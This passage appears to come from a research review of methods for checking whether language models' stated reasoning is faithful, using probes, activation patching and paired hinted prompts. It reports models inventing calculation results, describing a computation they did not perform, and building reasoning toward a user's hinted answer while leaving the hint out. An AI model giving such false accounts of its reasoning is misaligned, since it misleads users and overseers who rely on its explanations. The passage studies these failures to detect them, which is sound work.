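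The example doesn't fit that account neatly. One of the published responses begins with the same wrong paper, then retracts it and gives "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. So the model had learned at least one correct answer. The "known answer" features may have correctly indicated that it knew something relevant, and the failure may have come afterwards, when the model produced a more famous title from the same field instead. The apology under suppression is also odd, because it gives a lack of context as the reason for declining. It includes a question about which area of research the user meant and a remark that Karpathy had written many influential papers.

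Either way, the signal tracks whether the subject is familiar to the model, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can answer the question. A model that has read a lot about a basketball player has probably read which sport he plays, but it may not know the answer to a detailed question about a well-known subject. Readers are likely to trust the model on such questions, since it can surround the wrong detail with plenty of correct ones.

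### Does the same circuit cover calculations?

Lindsey and colleagues do not report whether the "can't answer" features were active when the model made up its cosine values. Their study therefore does not show whether a missing calculation activates the same features as a missing fact, which is the important question for the cosine problem.

There are reasons to expect some overlap. The "can't answer" features respond to the assistant saying it has too little information, which isn't specific to names, and the dialogue format that activates them by default was also present in the cosine prompts. But the other groups are more specialised. The "unknown name" features fire on surnames, and the researchers describe the "known answer" features in terms of people and things the model has probably read about. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the self-knowledge they found may be specific to recalling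 facts and needn't imply any other kind.

If the circuit does extend to arithmetic, it could fail there as it did for Karpathy. The cosine, the multiplication by 5 and the rounding down are all familiar, and only the size of the number makes the answer too hard for the model to compute. A signal that tracked whether the model recognised this type of problem would be positive, and would switch off the default refusal just before the one step the model can't do. This is a guess, but it would explain why the model approached the easy and the impossible problem with equal confidence.

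Timing may matter too. The refusal in the Batkin example depended on the first word of the response, but in the cosine responses the model was several lines into a worked solution before it needed the missing value. It can be hard for the model to change course by then. In the same study, when a trick prompt led Claude 3.5 Haiku to begin giving instructions for making a bomb, it usually finished the sentence before it objected, and features for the start of a new sentence helped produce the "However". Once the model has written "cos(23423) ≈ 0.", almost nothing but a digit can follow, so "can't answer" features could be quite active at that point and still have no visible effect.

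To distinguish between these explanations, someone with access to the model could measure the "can't answer" features at the start of the response, just before the claim about a calculator and just before the digit, and compare them with the same positions in the square-root response. If the features are inactive throughout, the model did not register that it lacked the answer, at least in those features. If they start high and then fall, something suppressed them. If they are active at the digit, the model was already committed to finishing the line. Amplifying them at the start of a sentence would then show whether the model can be made to say that it has no value for the cosine.

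Outside researchers could adapt Ferrando and colleagues' method to an open model. They would sort calculations, instead of names, into those the model gets right in one pass and those it gets wrong. Then they would look for a feature that separates the two groups for cosines, products, logarithms and roots alike. The feature should work for every type of calculation, because otherwise the search might return a feature for large numbers.

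### Predicting success from the question alone

A simpler approach ignores the circuit and asks whether activations at the end of a question predict if the answer will be right. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this on six open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, let the model answer and marked the answer. Their probe is a single direction,

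w = (mean activation before correct answers) − (mean activation before wrong answers),

and the score for a new question is how far its activation lies along w, measured from the midpoint between the two means. They fixed w using general trivia questions and then applied it unchanged to other subjects. The table shows the range of AUCs across the six models.

| Questions | Example | AUC |
|---|---|---|
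| General trivia (used for training) | The collective name of the four holy books of Hinduism | 0.73–0.83 |
| Cities | The country Hungerford is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| Notable people | The year Thabo Mbeki was born | 0.68–0.83 |
| Olympic medals | The country that won the men's team gymnastics in 1948 | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 5 plus 2 | 0.78–0.86 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | The total number of clips sold over two months | 0.50–0.60 |

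In the paper's table, a direction learned from trivia predicts success on simple arithmetic about as well as it does on trivia, but it is nearly useless for word problems that take several steps. The paper's summary, that the direction fails to carry over from facts to mathematical reasoning, therefore fits only the word problems. The arithmetic result gives some support to the idea of a shared signal, since those questions have nothing to do with familiar names. The cosine problem is hard to classify because a cosine is a single operation on a number, like the arithmetic questions, but working it out would take many steps, like the word problems.

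The activations may still contain information about success on word problems, despite this failure. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate direction on each set of questions, each direction predicted success fairly well within its own set. However, the directions from the smaller sets were mostly unrelated, and the researchers suspect that some had picked up quirks of a particular dataset that happen to correlate with correct answers.

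Some of the models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed for a specific format. The questions that drew this response had the lowest scores, below those the models tried to answer and got wrong. The researchers suggest that the direction therefore also measures confidence, and that a model says "I don't know" only when its confidence is very low. If so, a model with moderately low confidence would guess, and a probe could detect low confidence that the answer doesn't reveal.

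Other work has extended these predictions to programming and to models that reason at length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts whether a model's first attempt at a program will pass its tests with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 from prompt length alone. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) finds that simple probes do worse when the model reasons extensively before answering. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, a linear probe reached 0.64 and a small neural network 0.76. The paper interprets this to mean that the signal is still present but no longer lies along one direction.

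### Hard for the model or just hard

An objection to all these predictions is that a probe may be detecting how hard the question is rather than whether this model can answer it, since hard questions get more wrong answers. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) shows that linear probes can read human ratings of difficulty from a model's activations, so this information is available to these probes.

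To partly address this, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the text of the questions, without access to the model's activations. On trivia, it beat the internal direction for five of the six models. Much of the internal direction's signal on trivia may therefore come from how obscure the questions are. But on simple arithmetic, the text classifier's AUC fell to between 0.34 and 0.53, while the internal direction's stayed near its trivia level. The activations therefore carried information that transferred better than the wording did. That information could still be a general signal of difficulty, which would transfer from obscure facts to hard sums.

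*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) applies a stricter control. Its preregistered test measures whether a model's internal activity early in its reasoning improves on a prediction made from the problem's difficulty. On new problems, the internal activity added nothing detectable, and a later search from 128 to 2,048 tokens into the reasoning found no better point. The paper also closely reconstructs an earlier positive result, which drops to chance when attempts at the same problem are compared. These findings concern signals during reasoning, so they don't directly refute probes that read the question beforehand, but they make those probes' high AUCs less impressive. The programming study's control for prompt length is also much weaker than a control for difficulty.

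A probe that detects only a problem's difficulty may be enough for someone who wants to send hard questions to a stronger model. To catch fabricated reasoning, though, an auditor has to distinguish between two responses to the same problem, one in which the model worked the answer out and one in which it made the answer up. Because the difficulty is the same in both, the probe would also flag a model that honestly solved a hard problem in its written reasoning.

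Comparing answers to one question removes the problem. The ranking probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) takes the activations h for two candidate answers, A and B, and computes

score = wᵀ(h_A − h_B).

The subtraction removes anything that depends only on the question. But such a probe needs two answers to compare, so it can't give a warning before the model has written anything.

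### Problems that have no answer

Related research studies questions that can't be answered from the information given. In an early example, *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin and colleagues (2023) asked models questions about a passage that didn't always contain the answer. According to a summary by Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, simple probes could separate the answerable questions from the others, and the signal carried over between datasets. When Slobodkin and colleagues erased this signal, the models became worse at abstaining. Mentioning in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable improved their measure of correct abstention by up to 80 points. So the models could use the distinction, but often didn't until the prompt raised the possibility.

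Xiros and colleagues apply this approach to mathematics. They used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 altered versions that lacked necessary information or contained a contradiction. Across seven models, a probe predicted whether a problem was solvable with AUCs from 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.87 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to reason. They call this the model's knowledge of solvability, but they trained the probe on whether each problem really had a solution, using activations from the model's written response. The probe could therefore be detecting conclusions the model had already written.

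The prompts are another possible source of error. Some warned that the problem might be unsolvable, and the most explicit prompt, which described the problem's flaw, appeared only with unsolvable problems. The researchers trained their probes on activations from all the prompting conditions together, so a probe might gain some accuracy just by detecting the warning.

*More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tests a similar probe on six models in English, French and Greek. The probe was most accurate in English and least accurate in Greek, even for models specialised in French or Greek. A single probe trained on all three languages did at least as well as separate probes for each language, so the signal is not simply a reaction to particular words.

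None of this settles the cosine case, because the question of what the cosine of 23,423 is has nothing missing, and a calculator can answer it. A probe that worked perfectly on these datasets should label it solvable. The model lacked a way to compute the value in the forward passes it had, and a signal for that could be quite separate from a signal for a badly posed problem.

Even where a signal exists, it may not affect the model's answer. Xiros and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sanyal and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's activations that tracks whether the model represents a problem as solvable. Steering along this direction did not change the final answers. Sanyal and colleagues infer that the model assesses a problem and produces its solution through largely separate processes. By contrast, changing the features for known and unknown names did change whether the models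 answered.

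## Checking whether a stated calculation took place

Internal signs of doubt don't settle whether a stated calculation took place, so an investigator has to examine the calculation itself. Knowing that the model had no calculator was enough to refute its claim to have used one. A statement such as "b is 7" is harder to check, because the model was able to calculate b but may not have done so.

### The procedure on a small example

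Suppose a prompt gives b = 3 + 4 and a = b + 5 and asks for a. The model writes that b is 7, so a is 12. The investigator looks for the claimed intermediate value, b = 7, in the activations at every token up to the one where the model writes 7. This usually means training probes on many similar problems to read the value of b.

To test whether the model uses a value that the probe can read, the investigator runs a second prompt with b = 2 + 4, records the activations at the position that the probe reads, and copies them into the run on the first prompt. Researchers call this activation patching. If the model calculates a from the value of b at that position, it will now add 5 to 6 and answer 11 instead of 12.

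But an answer of 11 has other possible explanations. The patched activations might contain only a copy of the digit 2, which the model adds to 4 later. If the second prompt also has a = b + 5, they might contain its finished answer, 11. Changing the second prompt to a = b + 6 helps rule out a copied answer, because both prompts then have the answer 12.

| What the patched activations contribute | Answer if the second prompt has a = b + 5 | Answer if the second prompt has a = b + 6 |
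|---|---|---|
| The sum, 6 | 11 | 11 |
| Only the digit 2 | 11 | 11 |
| The finished answer | 11 | 12 |
| Nothing the model uses | 12 | 12 |

With a = b + 6, an answer of 11 can't be the second prompt's finished answer. But this version can't detect whether a finished answer was transferred, because a transferred 12 looks the same as no effect. Neither version distinguishes the sum from the copied digit, so the investigator also has to patch the digit separately or remove it from the patch.

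### When sub-answers appear

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used probes and patching to find when models compute the values in simple chained equations. In a typical problem, the model is given A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3 and must find A. Following worked examples in the prompt, it restated both equations, wrote B = 5, substituted this into the equation for A and finished with A = 6. The models solved almost all of these problems.

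The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at each token position and layer. With h for the residual stream there, the probe computes

scores = W h + c

and predicts the digit with the highest score. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems, tested it on 2,000 others, and counted a value as available once the best layer's probe was more than 90% accurate.

In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the best probe accuracy before the chain was 50.5% for B and 17.9% for A. Within the chain, accuracy for both was above 97%. B first passed the threshold in "B = 5" and A in "A = 6", as they did in all nine models tested on this kind of problem. For six of the nine, accuracy for A before the chain was 17.8% or 17.9%. This similarity suggests that those probes had learned only to predict the most common digit.

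When the problem included an equation that the answer didn't need, the probes never read its value with more than 44% accuracy, even during the chain. That fits a model that works out values as it needs them.

Kudo and colleagues patched activations, replacing them in blocks that covered one equation and four layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the value the model wrote for B barely changed when they patched B = 2 + 3 in the problem statement, but it did change when they patched the equation where the model had restated it. The final answer depended mainly on the later part of the chain of thought. The researchers conclude that the chains are faithful in these experiments. In some other model families, the problem statement weakly influenced the written value of B.

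The layout makes this result more likely, because the model restates each equation just before solving it, so the numbers it needs are close by. Kudo and colleagues also do not address whether the model's state before the chain influences what it writes in the chain. Their result still shows how a step the model really calculated appears in its internal state. The value becomes readable there at about the time the model writes it, it depends on the numbers in the text, and later steps depend on it.

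The probe readings from before the chain are weaker evidence than the patching results. A probe can learn to match activations for "2 + 3" with the label 5, even if the model hasn't added anything. Kudo and colleagues guarded against this by making sure no arithmetic expression appeared in both the training and test problems. But a probe might still partly predict a sum from traces of its two numbers.

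### Copied, mixed or computed

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, examines this weakness of probes. Its basic tool is a set of prompts that are identical except for one digit, so any difference between their later activations must come from that digit. Subtracting each set's average activation lets a probe ignore what the prompts in that set share.

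The experiments used two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Ouro, a model that runs its stack of layers several times. At the last token of the prompt, probes with this subtraction identified a digit copied from the question with an average accuracy of 79% to 88% in three of the models and 92% to 97% in the smaller Ouro. Standard probes, which use one prompt at a time, had an accuracy of 12% to 27% at first and at most 52% after training on about 45,000 questions. So a standard probe often fails to find a digit that is present.

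A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model did the calculation. The subtraction probes could read a number from an irrelevant sentence and even the name of a colour. If everything in the prompt leaves a trace at the prompt's last token, a probe that seems to read a sum may itself be combining traces of the two numbers.

Shalev Merin therefore tests in stages whether the model computed a sum. The first stage compares a probe on the model's activations with a probe that receives only the input digits, encoded separately. If the activation probe does no better, copies of the digits are enough to explain its accuracy. If it does better, the model has combined the digits in some way.

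Combining them isn't the same as adding them, because a general mixture of two digits makes many functions of them readable, including the sum and the difference. To check for this, the study uses twin problems that differ only in whether the operation is plus or minus. After removing the copies, it measures how much of the remaining variation in the activations goes with the sum, S(sum), and how much with the difference, S(diff):

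D₊ = S(sum) − S(diff), on the plus problems

D₋ = S(diff) − S(sum), on the minus problems

I = (D₊ + D₋)/2

If a model calculates the required value, both D₊ and D₋ should be positive. A state that favours sums regardless of the operation would have a positive D₊ and a negative D₋, which cancel out. The study's threshold for I is an additional condition, set at 30% or more of the average share of variation associated with the required value. None of the 420 simulated mixtures used to set this threshold reached it.

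The last stage is a more selective form of patching. It removes the directions that represent the copied digit, then replaces only the part of the activations that represents the suspected value. The effect is compared with that of replacing a random part of the same kind. This worked in a control where Qwen2.5-7B was given a city and had to name the capital of its country without writing the country's name. Replacing the country component at the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. At the last token of the prompt, the country was readable with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but replacing it there had no effect on the answer. Even replacing the whole state at that token had no effect through layer 20.

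### What the replacements showed

Shalev Merin then repeated Kudo and colleagues' task with Qwen2.5-7B. Before the model wrote its chain of thought, standard probes read the sub-answer with 0.64 accuracy and the final answer with 0.32, compared with 0.505 and 0.179 in the original study. The model had also combined the operands to a degree that copies of them could not explain. On this evidence alone, the model seems to have at least a partial sub-answer before it writes anything.

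The other tests don't confirm that. The twin problems were inconclusive because the activations favoured the difference on both plus and minus problems. This doesn't show that the sum was absent, since the same pattern appeared in a control, three tokens before the model wrote a value it calculated correctly.

Patching was more informative. In a short layout, where the model writes "b = 5, a = 6" without restating the equation, replacing the whole state at the end of b's equation in the problem changed the value of b that the model wrote in 96% of pairs, and so did replacing only the copied digit. Replacing the part that represents b changed it in 2% of pairs with the copy removed and 30% with the copy left in. Someone who left the copy in would have concluded that the model computed the sum early, when most of the effect came from the digit.

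In a small, unplanned check on 40 pairs in Kudo and colleagues' longer layout, replacing the whole state in the problem statement from layer 12 onwards never changed the written b. Shalev Merin concludes that, when there is a chain, these tests can't determine whether the model holds b before it starts writing.

The evidence is stronger when the model answers directly. Five tokens separate b's equation from the token just before the answer, and the study replaced the activations at all five, in every layer. In pairs with the same final answer but different values of b, like the a = b + 6 version of the small example, the answer changed to the one expected from a transferred b in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. Replacing the operand's token had that effect in 88% to 90%. So these five positions do not carry b forward as a separate value. The model seems to go back to the original numbers in its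 late layers.

For pairs with different final answers, the same replacement produced the second prompt's answer in about 8% of cases, mostly through the "=" just before the answer. That position therefore contains some information that depends on b, perhaps a weak form of the answer itself.

These replacements support the view that the model has no separate sub-answer ready in advance, but only for one of the nine original models, on single-digit problems that it solved. The late use of the operands would also fit a model that had memorised the answer to every small combination. The method generalises more easily than the result, since it can show which positions the model uses, which could not be determined from the probe accuracies of 0.64 and 0.58 (the model's best at the last prompt token without a chain).

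### Answers settled before the chain

On other tasks, models do seem to have an answer before they write any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on questions with two possible answers. One task was to decide whether a sentence about sport is plausible, for example. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activations at the colon. Its direction was

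w = (mean activation before "yes" answers) − (mean activation before "no" answers).

This resembles the direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used, but theirs predicts whether the answer will be right, while this one predicts which answer the model will give after its reasoning. The table shows results for the largest model of each family, with accuracy in percent, first without and then with a chain of thought.

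| Task | Gemma 2 9B, accuracy | Gemma 2 9B, probe AUC | Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy | Qwen 2.5 7B, probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4 → 87.8 | 0.999 | 75.2 → 87.0 | 1.000 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8 → 88.6 | 0.996 | 87.0 → 86.4 | 0.998 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 77.8 → 89.0 | 0.956 | 79.6 → 87.0 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4 → 89.6 | 0.878 | 78.4 → 88.6 | 0.778 |

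The probes were weakest on logical deduction, where Cox and colleagues think the models often work out the answer during the chain of thought. However, the probe predicted Qwen 2.5 7B's eventual answers about anachronisms perfectly, even though reasoning raised the model's score by almost 12 points. The prompts for direct answers were different, so the model may have used its knowledge less well when it had to answer immediately.

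This doesn't contradict the arithmetic results. A model can detect, without working through any steps, that a historical sentence mentions a device from the wrong century. When discussing earlier work by Cox, Kudo and colleagues make the same distinction between questions a model can answer from knowledge and problems it has to work through.

Cox and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects the answer by adding a multiple of w at every token after the prompt. This reversed the model's answer in more than half of cases. Random directions of the same length reversed fewer answers, but the share approached 50% at high strengths, as random guessing would produce on a two-option question. The difference was clearest in the two larger models, where random directions had less effect. In a separate model trained to reason, adding either kind of direction changed few answers.

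When steering produced a wrong answer, the reasoning chain often either contained false premises that supported the new answer or stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. GPT-5-mini classified the chains, so the exact proportions depend on how it classified them. In the chains with false premises, the researchers had in effect caused fabricated reasoning, because steering towards an answer led the model to produce the premises that the text gave as grounds for it.

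However, the steering continued while the model wrote, so it could change the reasoning as well as the conclusion. The steering therefore doesn't show that an undisturbed model had fixed its answer at the colon. The chains whose conclusions did not follow from their premises are better evidence on this point, because the written premises can't explain the change in the answer.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer

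In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer through longer chains of reasoning in nine open models on seven sets of problems. At the end of each written step, they used the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They counted the model as committed when the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the text had already stated that answer.

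Internal commitment and the text matched on 61.9% of steps on average. The researchers sorted the mismatches into overlapping types and classed 58.0% as "confabulated steps", in which the probability barely changed from one step to the next. They interpret most of these as text written after the model had settled on its answer.

Steps called "confabulated" may contain nothing false, so the name is misleading. In one example, a 14-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.97 from the first step, then worked out the average speeds of five runners. Its calculations were all correct and led to the same answer. The model did this arithmetic in its written steps, so they would count as fabricated only if it presented them as the source of an answer it had reached without them.

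The definition also includes steps without early commitment. A step qualifies if the readout and the text disagree and the readout is flat, which can happen when the text has already given the answer but the readout stays low. Li and colleagues estimate that 85% of these steps came from responses that did not meet their criterion for committing early. The 58% therefore does not measure the share of mismatches in which a model wrote reasoning for show.

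Two interventions give some support to the researchers' interpretation. Replacing the text of steps that fell only into this category changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Cutting the chain at such a step gave an accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. Part of that difference could be due to where the steps occur, since a later cut preserves more of the reasoning. Still, both results would be surprising if the steps were essential.

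The most striking example is a multiple-choice physics question. Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option, B, a probability of at least 0.89 throughout its 15 steps, but its written calculation arrived at 0.5 m/s instead of the correct 1.58 m/s. The model then wrote that its solution matched none of the options.

The readout measures only the probability of a letter, so it doesn't establish that the model knew the answer and wrote a sham calculation. The model could have favoured B without knowing anything about the speed. Reordering the options would help to settle this, because a model that knew the answer should favour its new letter. The written calculation doesn't look like motivated reasoning either, since a model working towards option B would probably have reached 1.58. The example does show that the readout and the written derivation can indicate different answers throughout a whole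 response, and that a reader would not learn this from the text.

Another example shows how the readout can miss an answer. In a problem about a minimum, Qwen2.5-14B derived and wrote down a lower bound of 16, but the readout still gave the answer a probability of 0.00. The probability rose to 1.00 only in the next step, when the model wrote that the minimum value was 16. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may track the model's readiness to output the answer token rather than its knowledge of the solution.

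They also removed the answer token's direction from the activations. In a test with 20 questions, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases. However, for each question they reported the strength that had the largest effect on the answer's probability, and at high strengths some outputs became repeated fragments of a word. The direction clearly influences the output, but this is weak evidence about when the model made its decision.

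### When the written steps matter

The simplest check is to compare a model's accuracy with and without written reasoning. In the 35 combinations of model and task for which Li and colleagues had both figures, average accuracy was 27.0% without written reasoning and 68.6% with it. What the models had computed before writing their reasoning was often not enough to produce a correct answer directly.

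Li and colleagues report that chains helped most on tasks where the text and the readout matched least, with a correlation of −0.42, but the result depends on a single set of problems. ProsQA, which asks models to find a route through a network of made-up categories, combines very large gains with very poor matches. Without it, the correlation is +0.09 and no longer statistically significant, so the result is weak evidence against monitoring a model by reading its chains.

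On ProsQA, the models almost never got the problems right when they answered directly, yet the readout suggested that they had the answer long before they wrote it. These results are hard to reconcile, because models that had the answer should have been able to give it. The readout may have been responding to a candidate name in the question, or the models may have failed to give direct answers in the required form. Until someone distinguishes between these possibilities, ProsQA is poor evidence that models solve hard problems internally and then write the solution for show.

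A gain in accuracy from written reasoning also doesn't show that the model uses the content of its steps. Redwood Research found that extra token positions can help even when they contain only meaningless filler. A fairer comparison would replace the reasoning with filler of the same length and measure how much of the gain remains.

A model may use its written steps even when it can do without them. Qwen2.5-7B answered 69% of Shalev Merin's chained equations correctly without writing any steps, but in Kudo and colleagues' experiments on the same task, it took its final answer from the values it had written. The investigator therefore has to test the response at hand, and the model's general ability is only a starting point. The cosine of 23,423 is a clearer case because the model could not produce the value directly and wrote no steps that could have led to it.

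### Inferences that don't hold

A model that commits to an answer early may still have done the calculation. For example, it may add two small numbers correctly while it reads the question and then write out the addition, in which case the answer has a sound basis. An early wrong answer followed by invented premises is much more worrying. A probe that detects only the commitment would give the same result in both cases, so the investigator also needs to find out what produced the early answer.

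A missing probe signal doesn't show that the model fabricated a step either. The copied digits in the minimal-pairs study were present even though standard probes mostly failed to read them, and the sub-answers in the arithmetic study weren't reliably readable until the model was about to write them. Before calling a step fabricated, an investigator should show that the same method detects the calculation in a similar problem that the model actually solves. Even then, the missing signal needs to be backed by other evidence, such as the varied hints in the cosine experiment.

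Tests that alter a finished chain can mislead in both directions. Suppose the model has written "b = 7, so a = 7 + 5 = 12" and only has to repeat the answer. If the investigator changes the 7s to 6s but leaves the 12, the model may copy the 12. The calculation would then seem not to have mattered, although the 12 may have depended on it when the model first wrote it. If the investigator instead changes the 12 to 11 and the model answers 11, the calculation may seem to have mattered, but the model could again be copying. It is better to stop the chain before the result, change the 7s, and let the model continue. Copying is a practical concern because Kudo and colleagues found that answers depend mostly on the latest part of the chain.

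A model may also keep its answer because it has noticed the alteration. Cox and colleagues point out that when someone inserts a mistake into the written reasoning for an easy question, we arguably want the model to give the correct answer anyway, even though that answer no longer follows from the text. In their own tests, models rarely changed their answers when an ellipsis replaced the written reasoning. This shows that the models could usually reach the same answers without it, but not how they reached them in the original response.

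### A real calculation with a false description

In Lindsey and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95 by combining an estimate of the sum's size with a separate path for the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

The model did calculate the sum, unlike the cosine, which it invented, but its description of the calculation was false. The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Explanations in its training data mostly describe the school method, while training rewarded any internal method that predicted the right number. The description therefore counts as fabricated reasoning, and a detector that looked only for signs that the model couldn't calculate the sum would miss it.

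The model gave this account after its answer, so the steps in it could not have produced the 95. If the model had first written that 6 and 9 make 15, carried the 1 and used these results to write the final digits, the same words could have been an accurate record. An investigator could test this by stopping the model after it writes the carried digit, changing the 1 to a 0 and checking whether the model then writes 85.

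## Checking whether the reasoning was built to reach a supplied answer

In the hinted cosine problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward from the user's suggested answer of 4. To find out whether another answer came from a hint, an investigator usually starts by comparing the model's answers with and without the hint.

### The paired-prompt test

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with A. An investigator asks the same question again, adding only that an expert thinks the answer is B, and the model answers B. If chance variation can't explain the switch, the added sentence caused it. If the model's written reasoning argues for B on its merits and never mentions the expert, it leaves out what changed the answer.

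The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) summarizes that paper as showing that a prompt's wording can bias a model's answer without the model's explanation revealing the source of the bias. The cosine experiment by Lindsey and colleagues was stricter because they could check whether the answer followed four different suggestions.

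### How often models mention the hint

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before a separate final answer. The models often failed to mention misleading hints that had influenced them. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek R1, an open model, mentioned the hint 39% of the time.

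*Lie to Me* also covers newer open models and uses a keyword search to look for the hint separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. The table shows the three models that almost never repeated the hint in the answer and the two that repeated it most consistently.

| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
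| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

Someone who sees only the first three models' final answers would almost never learn that there was a hint. We can't compare R1's 95.5% directly with the earlier 39%, because the two studies used different questions and hints, and because a keyword search also counts sentences that mention the hint only to dismiss it. *Lie to Me* presents these percentages as a guide to the direction and rough size of the gap.

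How often models follow a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models followed sycophancy hints, which invite the model to please the user, 45.5% of the time, compared with 14.5% for an expert's opinion and 9.1% for a majority view. They mentioned the sycophancy hints in 43.6% of responses, which the paper interprets as a sign of hidden influence. But the 45.5% and 43.6% figures don't show how many of the responses that followed a sycophancy hint also mentioned it.

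### Motivated, resistant and aligned answers

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, combined paired prompts with probes. They tested three open models, Qwen3 8B in its reasoning mode, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, on questions from four multiple-choice datasets. The datasets were MMLU (many academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and AQuA (algebra word problems). They used 3,200 questions from each dataset for training and 800 for testing, except for ARC-Challenge, where they used 800 and 200.

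There were three types of hint. A sycophancy hint attributes a particular answer to an expert. A consistency hint inserts an earlier turn in which the model seems to have given that answer already, and the user then asks it to explain. A metadata hint puts the answer's letter in an XML tag that labels it as the correct choice. For every question, each option was hinted at in turn, whether or not it was correct.

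They then labelled each response by comparing it with the model's answer to the unhinted question:

- **Motivated:** the model switched to the hinted option.
- **Resistant:** the hint pointed to a different option, and the model kept its original answer.
- **Aligned:** the hint pointed to the option the model had already chosen, and it chose that option again.

By these definitions, the hinted cosine response is motivated, because Claude 3.5 Haiku answered −5 without the hint and 4 with it. The square-root response would be aligned, assuming the model also answers 4 without a hint.

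Consistency hints produced the most motivated answers and metadata hints the fewest. Gemma, the smallest model, switched more often than the other two.

To focus on hidden influence, Mirtaheri and Belkin removed responses whose reasoning contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". On a subset of responses, this filter caught nearly every mention of a hint that GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had found. They did not filter responses to the consistency hint, because it appears as the model's own earlier answer and has no name to search for. The reasoning in some of those responses may refer to it openly.

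### A probe that compares examples

Most of the probes described so far look for a single direction in the activations. Mirtaheri and Belkin used a Recursive Feature Machine, which scores a new activation vector x by its similarity to labelled examples x₁, x₂ and so on:

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + …

K(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)) / L)

The kernel K measures similarity. It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by L. The matrix M determines which differences count, so two activations that differ only in an irrelevant direction can still be very similar. Training sets the weights α.

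The method starts with some M and fits the α's. It then measures how steeply f changes in each direction at the training examples, and builds a new M from the average:

M ← average of ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Mirtaheri and Belkin ran 10 rounds, each time giving more weight to the directions that strongly affected the prediction in the previous round. The resulting probes mostly beat linear ones, especially before the model had written any reasoning. However, linear probes did better for Llama at the end of the reasoning.

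### Recovering the hint

In a preliminary test, the researchers trained probes to identify the hinted option from the activations at the last token of the chain. Accuracy was above 86% for Qwen and Gemma in every setting, compared with 20% or 25% for guessing. Llama's accuracy was lower but still well above chance.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked the signal through the chain of thought for Qwen on MMLU with the sycophancy hint. At layer 20, accuracy was 0.99 at the start, fell towards the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and rose to 0.95 near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

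This doesn't show that the model used the hint, because the probes could also recover the hinted option when the model chose a different one. Shalev Merin's minimal pairs showed that even an irrelevant sentence can leave a readable trace at later tokens. The signal returns near the decision, which suggests that the hint may have influenced the answer, but a model about to write a letter might attend to every letter suggested in the prompt, including ones it rejects. To test this, a researcher could patch in the signal from a prompt that hints at another option and check whether the answer changes. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes rely on have any causal role.

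### Detecting a motivated answer

In the main experiment, probes applied to the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any reasoning, separated motivated responses from all others with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.82 across the models, datasets and hint types. So these activations often contain some indication that the model will switch, though a monitor with an AUC in this range would still make many mistakes.

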